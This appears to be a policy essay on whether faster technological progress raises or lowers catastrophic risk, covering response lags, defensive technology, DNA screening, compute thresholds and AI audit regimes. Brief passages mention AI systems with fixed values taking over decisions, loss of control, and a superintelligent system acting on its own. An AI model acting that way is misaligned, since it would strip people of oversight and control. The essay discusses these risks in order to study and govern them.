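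Undervaluing survival does not by itself reverse the case for growth. In the illustrative version, the hazard that people accept is eventually proportional to *V*^(−0.8), where *V* is the value they place on survival. If they valued survival at only a twentieth of its true value, they would accept about 11 times as much hazard. The hazard would still fall as they grew richer, but from a much higher level.

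Rivalry is a bigger problem for the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. In an online discussion of an early draft, one participant objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Greater wealth would pay for more weapons without reducing that fear. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that the danger of an AI race depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical problems. Growiec and Prettner add in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that people might recognise a danger only after AI systems with fixed values have taken over the decisions, when being willing to pay for safety would no longer help.

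### When safeguards arrive late

The single planner also responds instantly, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. Technology grows in proportion to (1 + *t*)^*n*, where *t* is time, while safeguards reduce the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*)². At *n* = 0.5, the hazard falls quickly enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving for ever. If technology speeds up to *n* = 1.5 and safeguards do not, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that a catastrophe becomes certain.

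Adding a response lag to their main model shows how long a delay is too long. Once people start giving up consumption for safety, the best value of *x* in the illustration falls by about 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent that technology advances. Suppose society always uses the *x* that suited the technology of *L* years earlier. If technology grows at rate *g*, *x* is too high by a factor of e^(0.6*gL*). The hazard depends on the square of *x*, so it is too high by a factor of e^(1.2*gL*).

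Now let technology advance *s* times as fast while the lag stays the same. The world spends 1/*s* as long at each level of technology, but its safeguards are more out of date. Total hazard from then on changes by a factor of

e^(1.2*gL*(*s* − 1)) / *s*.

With *g* at 2 per cent, the factor is as follows.

| Response lag | Technology twice as fast | Technology ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 |
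| 5 years | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 15 years | 0.72 | 2.6 |
| 30 years | 1.03 | 65 |

If governments respond to new risks without a lag, faster progress always makes the world safer. If they take 15 years, as they did with CFCs, doubling the pace of progress still reduces total hazard, but a tenfold acceleration more than doubles the hazard. The break-even lag, at which acceleration leaves total hazard unchanged, is about 29 years for a doubling and 11 years for a tenfold acceleration.

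These break-even points depend on *γ*, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner used a standard economic estimate, and on *α* and *β*, which they chose for illustration. The break-even points also leave out transition risk, which would make faster progress look worse if *ζ* were above 1. But whatever the exact values, a large enough acceleration makes any fixed lag too long, as long as out-of-date safeguards let the hazard grow exponentially with the lag while faster progress reduces exposure only in proportion to its speed. If institutions sped up by the same factor as technology, a 15-year lag would shrink to 18 months during a tenfold acceleration, and total hazard would fall to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been.

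## Can protective technology be built before dangerous technology?

A government that takes 15 years to respond to a danger could still be ready if the protection existed before the danger did. The idea is old. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities to defend themselves. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical. The modern version, differential technology development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

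### Changing the order of inventions

*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In 2019, Bostrom defined it more fully as slowing down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies.

The order in which technologies arrive matters even if every feasible one is eventually built. A reliable missile shield, for example, would have had a very different effect before the superpowers had long-range nuclear missiles than it would now. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject, notes that Bostrom rejected the argument that, because people will eventually build anything feasible, trying to steer technology is futile.

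Suppose a weapon arrives in 2040, the defence against it arrives in 2060, and each year in between carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18 per cent. If funders bring the defence forward by ten years and regulators delay the weapon by five, the gap shrinks to five years and the total risk falls to about 5 per cent, even though people still build both technologies.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They propose delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, limit the harm another technology can do. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, for example by using a virus that cannot copy itself to deliver a gene therapy. Substitutes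 provide the same benefit with less risk. They cite clean energy as a precedent, because governments have promoted it ahead of dirtier alternatives.

The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and his co-authors find that both are sometimes possible, which is probably right.

### Who chooses?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to build technology that favours defenders and spreads power instead of concentrating it. In *d/acc* (2025), he defended the idea by considering what would happen if each part of it were removed in turn.

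Without the emphasis on defence, power might be widely spread, but attacks would be easy, leading to constant danger or a protector who takes over and never leaves. Without decentralisation, the people in charge may cause the harm or make it worse. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which was very slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked for a time in some areas, including nuclear weapons.

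In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls his position "coceleration", the acceleration of both safety and capability. He uses "safety" very broadly, to include laws, norms and changes to the physical world. Coceleration doesn't mean going as fast as possible on both. Nielsen would like progress in governance to set the timetable for companies, whereas at present progress in AI sets the timetable for people working on governance.

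| Approach | Who chooses the technologies | Should power be decentralised? |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technology development (Sandbrink and colleagues) | Mainly governments, research funders and companies | The principle leaves this open |
| Defensive acceleration (Buterin) | Many independent builders, users and donors | Yes, it is half the point |
| Coceleration (Nielsen) | Markets where they reward safety, new institutions where they don't | Largely: it must preserve liberal values, and no central body should decide what is true |

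Buterin is right that easy defence helps free societies, since people who can protect themselves have less need for a strongman. But some of the best protection is hard to decentralise. A vaccination campaign needs someone to buy the doses, and a disease-monitoring network is little use if nobody has the authority to act on its warnings.

### How long do defenders have?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why defenders get some time but not much. Training the world's best model costs more every year, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. A government can keep track of the leading developers by watching a few huge computing centres. But to stop terrorists from using AI to attack a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting easier to reach.

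Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a few actors first have a capability and when it becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by keeping their newest models private for a while. Better forecasts also help, because they let defenders start before any model has the capability.

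In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call what people should do in that time "societal adaptation", which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They add that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. A hospital, for example, can adapt to AI-assisted hacking by repairing its software or by keeping paper records so that it can treat patients during an attack.

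Defenders have little time to prepare before a capability of the best closed models reaches open models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI puts open models about four months behind. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models. That comparison covered only cyber tasks, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

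| Defence | Time it took | Ready within four months? | Ready within seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations patch half of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit | About 55 days after a patch is available | Yes | Yes |
| A national regulator authorises a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine | About 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome | No | No |
| Half the world's population completes a first course of vaccine | About 24 months after the genome | No | No |

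The patching figure comes from Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches. If organisations kept fixing flaws at the same rate, 22 per cent would still be open after four months and 7 per cent after seven. In practice the last flaws take longer to fix, because the slowest organisations are the ones left. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

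The four-month buffer is too short to develop and manufacture a new vaccine. An international campaign aims to have a vaccine ready 100 days after scientists identify a new virus, which would just fit into the buffer, but factories would still have to make billions of doses. Biological defences therefore have to be in place before the buffer starts.

Faster progress could also shorten the buffer. Suppose open developers are always one doubling of capability behind. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, defenders would have two months instead of four, even though the gap in capability had not changed. They would lose that time just when institutions were under the most pressure to respond.

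### Letting defenders go first

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company instead gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain software much of the world relies on, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

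The model found many flaws, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had escaped notice for 27 years. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws the model had found. But when Anthropic announced the programme, it said developers had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had discovered.

A head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws assumed that they fix every one they find. If defenders find 90 of the flaws, and attackers with an equally good model then find 90 per cent of those still open, the number the attackers find depends on how many the defenders have fixed.

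| Share of the discovered flaws that defenders have fixed | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Half | about 50 |
| All | 9 |

Mozilla can send an update to most of its users within days, but a hospital may have to check that a patch won't disable its scanners, and a water company may run equipment whose manufacturer no longer exists. Giving large software companies a few months of early access may help hospitals and water companies little unless someone also pays for repairs. Toner suggests a large programme to train the operators of critical infrastructure and help them change their practices.

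The number of flaws fixed is also only indirect evidence of success. Fewer successful attacks would be better evidence, but it is hard to know how many would have happened otherwise. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. Washington's ban of June 2026, for example, also kept out foreign security specialists. Buterin worries about this kind of central control, though a public release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

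### Checking DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from scratch needs its DNA. Few people can make long stretches of DNA themselves, so most order it from companies, which can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. DNA orders are a similar bottleneck for biology, though a much weaker one because machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench are improving.

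Several large suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Members of their consortium account for about 80 per cent of the market, by a common estimate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to rules under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

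Screening software costs little, and two non-profit projects offer it free. Companies pay mostly for staff to examine suspicious orders. They may also lose impatient customers to competitors that don't screen, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory.

Tests of screening for DNA orders have had mixed results. Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 sent them. The order came from a legitimate organisation, and a few fragments are not a virus, but a determined customer could probably have got past most of the suppliers' screening.

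AI creates another gap because it can redesign a toxin so that the DNA encoding it no longer resembles the original. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that many such designs got past existing screening software. They worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. This is a small-scale example of differential technology development. However, the tests were done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

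### Cleaning the air

Screening cannot stop a natural pandemic, or a virus that someone makes without ordering DNA. Cleaner indoor air would help in both cases, and it works without anyone having identified the virus. In a standard simple model, the chance that a person in a room becomes infected is

1 − e^(−*D*/*k*),

where *D* is the person's exposure with ordinary ventilation and *k* is how many times more clean air the room now gets. If *D* is 0.5, the chance is 39 per cent. Doubling the clean air lowers it to 22 per cent, and five times as much lowers it to about 10 per cent.

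Protective measures that are too weak alone can be enough in combination. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because good air filtering slows its spread and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three people, and people who take these precautions infect nobody. With the precautions alone, each case infects 1.2 others on average, so the epidemic grows. It also grows with only filtering that halves transmission, because each case then infects 1.5 others. With both, each case infects 0.6 others, and the epidemic shrinks.

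It is well established that ultraviolet light can disinfect air. In Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) exposed guinea pigs to air from a hospital ward with tuberculosis patients. The proportion of animals infected was 35 per cent with untreated air and less than 10 per cent when ultraviolet lights were on in the ward.

Evidence from people's daily lives is weaker. In a trial in three Australian care homes, residents with working air purifiers in their bedrooms had fewer respiratory infections than those with sham ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. People also catch infections in dining rooms, on buses and at home, so cleaning the air in one room may achieve much less than the formula implies.

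A portable purifier costs a few hundred dollars, plus filters and electricity, but protection against a far worse pathogen would cost much more. Nielsen repeats an observation, probably first made by the researcher Carl Shulman, that a high-containment laboratory costs only a small multiple of what San Francisco property costs per square foot, with both very roughly $1,000. The comparison suggests that rich societies could secure their buildings if the threat became bad enough. Replacing or refitting those buildings would take decades, so a few months' warning would be far too short.

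### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society slowly, think resilience should be the main response to misuse. They argue that an AI model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be advertising or an attempt to steal a password, and the model has only the text, while an email provider can see that the same sender has written to ten thousand strangers. They also fear that restricting advanced AI to a few organizations would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, so that one failure could affect millions of people.

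Toner agrees that permanent restriction would be invasive and would eventually fail. But she supports limited restrictions to gain time, which seems the better position. A few months' delay is very useful to a software company that can fix thousands of flaws in that time, but much less useful to a country that would need ten years to improve its ventilation.

Resilience also has limits. It works only if the first attacks are small enough for a society to survive and learn from. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possible loss of control of AI. She also doubts that adaptation would work against a superintelligent system acting on its own. Buterin found the most compelling objection to his first essay to be that there may not be time to build this protection if superintelligence is only a few years away.

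### Protection that creates new dangers

A tool that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. Even a repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. DNA screening has the same problem, since a good list of dangerous sequences would interest the people it is meant to stop. Cryptography can partly solve this by letting a supplier check an order without seeing the list, and without revealing the customer's design to whoever runs the check.

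It can also be hard to tell a protective technology from a dangerous one. Nielsen points out that early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to CFCs to make refrigerators safer. A committee applying the principle of differential development would very probably have approved the switch, and it would have taken decades to discover that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer.

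This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's long list of good and bad inventions, but a weaker one against broad protection. Clean air, spare hospital capacity and reliable backups would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has thought of, but not against all of them. Nielsen worries about cheap, destructive technologies that no defence could stop, and gives the deliberately far-fetched example of a recipe for making a large black hole on Earth. The only protection against that would be for nobody to explore that branch of science.

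### Who pays for everyone's safety?

Markets supply too little of this kind of protection because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose an air-cleaning system costs a school $1,000 a year and saves the school $400 in sick pay and pupils' families $2,000 in lost work. Society would gain $1,400, but the school would lose $600, so it doesn't buy the system.

One remedy is to tax whatever creates the danger. Nielsen thinks a tax on dangerous AI is worth exploring but would be very hard to set. Nobody can measure the danger in an AI model nearly as well as governments can measure carbon dioxide. They can measure a tonne of it exactly, yet the Obama administration estimated the damage a tonne does at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at more than $200.

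Buterin prefers liability, and suggests that the owners of equipment should be partly liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it in a catastrophic attack. This would give every power company and laboratory a reason to improve its security, and would reach many organisations that a law about AI developers would miss. But it could ruin a small hospital that had done its best to protect its equipment, and it would not cover armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

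He also wants better ways to fund projects that benefit everyone but have no customers. In quadratic funding, which he helped develop, a project with many small donors gets more matching money than one with a few large donors. Critics say that in practice this favoured well-known apps over the obscure software that other programs depend on. In his newer scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time, and AI extends their judgements to thousands of others. Such schemes may suit open-source software, where a small grant can pay for important repairs. Vaccine factories and new ventilation cost far more, so most of the money for them will have to come from governments.

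## Can institutions be made faster?

Protective technology will not be ready for every danger, so it still matters how quickly governments can act. Officials have to draft a new rule, consult the people it would affect, get it through a vote and defend it in court. Suppose drafting takes 12 months and the other stages take 36. If AI cuts drafting to one month, the total falls only from 48 months to 37. If capability doubles every six months, it would grow about 72-fold in 37 months, compared with 256-fold in 48.

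Legal changes can save much more time than faster drafting. In this example, consultation takes six of the 36 months, voting takes 12 and lawsuits take 18.

| Change (each row adds to the one above) | Drafting | Consultation | Voting | Lawsuits before the rule applies | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 48 |
| AI drafts the rule | 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 37 |
| The rule applies while courts review it | 1 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 19 |
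| An earlier law already lets an agency act | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Governments could have made the last two changes before computers existed. Both are also riskier than faster drafting. A bad rule might bind people for 18 months before a court struck it down, and legislators who give an agency standing authority must do so before they know how the agency will use it.

### Deciding in advance

An if-then commitment specifies a trigger and the response to it in advance. American stock exchanges have one for crashes. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, as it did on four days in March 2020. Nobody had to meet to decide this, because everyone could see the index and the exchanges could halt trading on their own.

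Sixteen AI companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below them. Some triggers have worked. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were in place before the public had access to the models, which is faster than any legislature could have responded.

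Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can rewrite its own trigger for pausing, and it has most reason to do so when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's decision is understandable, since a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one takes its place. The same reasoning supports triggers that bind every developer, which only a law can provide.

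Someone also has to judge whether a trigger has occurred. One trigger in Anthropic's policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, the company's system card and its investor filing, issued a day apart, appeared to differ on whether that had happened.

### Thresholds that go stale

Many AI rules use computing power as the trigger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, so regulators can act before there is a finished model to test.

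The threshold of 10^25 operations becomes a weaker guide to a model's ability each year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10^25 operations would take only about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. Anthropic informally estimates that improvements made after the initial training add roughly another threefold a year. Together, the two trends would reduce the figure to about 1.2 × 10^23 over the same period, or 1/81 of the threshold.

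Models can also use more computing power when they answer. Bengio and colleagues explain that this lets a model work through intermediate steps before answering, which has brought especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this extra computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The model R1 was built on had been trained with about a third of the computing power in the EU's threshold.

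Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. A fixed threshold therefore covers some models that need little attention and excludes others that need more. To account for this, the EU's law lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

Updating a trigger can be slow too. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent in an afternoon, but trading continued because the exchanges' trigger for a halt was 10 per cent. The revised trigger took effect almost three years later, in April 2013.

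### Leaving the details to specialists

A parliament can set the aim of a law and let specialists write the technical rules. The EU has tried this in two ways. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the duties for high-risk AI. The code of practice for general-purpose models went much better. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants. They finished in July 2025, about ten months after they began and two months late.

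Part of the reason is that standards committees need broad agreement among national delegations, while the experts could listen to everyone and then decide. The experts' code is also voluntary, so a company that disliked the result could decline to sign, as Meta did. A binding standard would have drawn more resistance.

Deadlines work better when missing them has consequences. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) proposes that an AI law include default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. A 1984 law banned landfilling any hazardous waste that had no treatment standard by May 1990. The Environmental Protection Agency met the deadline, although a federal court threw out some of its rules two years later. Kornbluh also describes a plan by Senator Mark Kelly to give agencies six months to publish hazard levels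 for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

The US Food and Drug Administration became much faster at reviewing drugs. In 1992 Congress allowed it to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return it agreed to target deadlines for its decisions. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002). However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

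That kind of improvement takes money. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, and the FDA's spending on drug oversight at $2.1 billion. The FDA has far more products to examine, but $10 million pays for few people with the skills to test the most advanced models.

### Private auditors under public supervision

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to deal with governments' shortage of expertise. In their proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator of their choice. The government checks the regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

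Private regulators could shorten the lag between technology and governance because they can change their tests without new legislation and pay salaries that a ministry can't. Competition gives them a reason to find better and cheaper methods. But it can also tempt them to be lenient, since the companies they regulate are their customers, so the plan depends on the government being able to tell good tests from bad ones.

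California adopted part of this design in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how the state's two new laws fit together. AB 1405 makes auditors register with the state and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state approves "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in AI risk. No company has to buy an audit, but one that does can present it as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if it is later sued.

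When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws, auditors did not have to register until January 2029, more than two years later. Nine days after signing, he ordered officials to prepare the system in 2027 instead. Much of the original delay was evidently a choice.

He also convened a panel of four experts, including Hadfield, whose advice informed recommendations the state published in November. The recommendations go much further than the laws. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would make independent testing compulsory, let the state revoke auditors' licences, and cut the time allowed for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes all require legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's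 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The most common objection is that companies will capture their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

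Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on a random selection of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

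California's panel similarly suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors. The Gujarat result is a strong reason to do so, but the idea will be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can check an auditor's reading by measuring the smoke from a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, so for now there would also be few auditors to choose from at random.

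### A regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. AI companies would probably provide most of its funding, so that it could attract leading experts and afford large-scale tests.

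It would identify the most advanced models by their test scores instead of their training compute, which avoids the stale thresholds described above. It would also update its evaluations, perhaps every three months at first. If capability doubles every six months, it grows about 1.4-fold between quarterly updates, compared with fourfold between annual ones. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

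Thirty days is short for a review, since METR needed 11 weeks to investigate the pace of research at one company. A reviewer with a month would depend largely on tests prepared in advance. The White House considered a longer period for the voluntary scheme it launched in June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access before release.

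Copying FINRA would also take longer than it seems. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and approves its work. AI has no such laws or agency. They cite the campaign group Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices stockbrokers adequately even with that support.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Elham Tabassi, Kat Duffy and a co-author list other gaps in the plan. Unlike an inspector of stockbrokers, someone testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities might come across secrets that foreign spies would want, so the body would need to handle classified information from its first day. Other countries might not trust an American body's verdicts, and the science of testing is immature. Tabassi and her co-authors do not think these problems justify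 waiting. They recommend monitoring models continuously instead of certifying them once, and separating the people who write the standards from those who run the tests.

The federal government has so far chosen something weaker. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, and submit to outside audits and board oversight. The first deadlines were set in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

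Three months from signature to auditors is very fast, and it was possible because nobody had to pass a law. For the same reason, nothing happens to a company that misses the dates. Each company will also choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The accord could still be useful if it creates records and routines that a later law makes compulsory.

Voluntary schemes are easy to restart but also easy to drop. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI. He signed his own in June 2026. Newsday reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

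### Governments that use AI

AI has already sped up some government work. A British tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, according to the government. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading that many responses by hand would have taken officials months. But Consult could not shorten the eight weeks the public had to write them.

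Saving time on one task does not always make government faster. In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried an AI assistant from Microsoft and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity.

AI could also help officials notice problems sooner. Chicago built a model to predict which restaurants would have serious hygiene violations. In a two-month test, inspectors using its predictions would have found the violations about a week earlier on average. Later analysis found that the model had relied heavily on which inspector had visited, because some inspectors report far more violations than others. A regulator that used such a model without checking it might send inspectors to the wrong places.

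Current AI systems can shorten drafting more easily than any other stage of lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that AI would help write its laws, with a target of making lawmaking 70 per cent faster. As an absolute monarchy, it has fewer votes and lawsuits to slow it down than a democracy does.

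Advice from AI needs similar care. Carvão and colleagues note that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial language models to interpret and even score AI bills, but that the results vary with the prompt and the model. The results also reflect values that users can rarely see. Two legislators could get confident but different assessments of the same bill.

Forecasts might give governments an earlier start. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best human forecasters still outperformed language models on its ForecastBench test, and estimated that the models would catch up in about a year. A more accurate forecast would shorten the lag only if officials had the authority and money to act on it.

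Reaching agreement is often the slowest step, and AI may help there too. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that reads the opinions of people in a small group, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants were members of the public discussing policy questions, and the results may not carry over to diplomats, who hide how far they are willing to compromise and whose governments can reject whatever they agree.

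Researchers at Forethought, where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, think governments should start preparing to use such tools now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing AI for forming accurate beliefs, making deals and advising decision-makers before the period of fastest change. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a government that adopts AI too slowly may become unable to understand or oversee the companies using it, while one that rushes may come to depend on unreliable or insecure systems. The case for preparing is persuasive but limited, because the measured gains so far are in reading, sorting and drafting, which take up less than half of the 37 months in the earlier example.

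AI will also create work for governments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make convincing fakes much easier to produce, so officials may need AI just to consult the public as well as they did before.

### Which delays are worth keeping

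Some delay serves no purpose, such as when a report waits six weeks for a committee's next meeting. But delay can also be useful. The FDA's 15 days' notice before a vaccine meeting gives outside scientists time to read the evidence and prepare objections. During a pandemic that wait may lead to too many deaths, but at other times it does little harm and helps catch mistakes.

| Source of delay | What the time is for | How to shorten it |
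|---|---|---|
| Reading evidence and public responses | Only getting through the work | Let AI sort them and people check a sample |
| Waiting for tests or trained staff | Mostly nothing, if the need was foreseeable | Pay for them before a crisis |
| Public consultation | Finding errors and giving affected people a say | Read the replies faster, but leave people time to write them |
| A vote in the legislature | Consent from elected representatives | Agree limited emergency powers in advance |
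| Court review | Stopping unlawful or unfounded orders | Act first in an emergency, with a prompt hearing afterwards |

People are more likely to obey a rule if they had a chance to influence it. If many people resist a rule that was written quickly, it can take longer to work than one that was written more slowly. This is the best argument for keeping consultation and votes, but it does not justify leaving all of them until after a danger has appeared.

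California's proposed emergency power is a sensible attempt to be fast and fair. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked, lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and investigate afterwards. Washington's ban on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was just as quick but had none of these protections. Neither kind of order could recall an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

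Emergency powers and voluntary accords can still add to what Ramzanali and Lenhart call regulatory debt. American privacy law shows how long such debt can last. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended a general code for personal data that banned secret databases and gave people the right to see and correct their records. Congress enacted it the following year, but only for federal agencies. More than 50 years later, Congress has still not extended it to companies.

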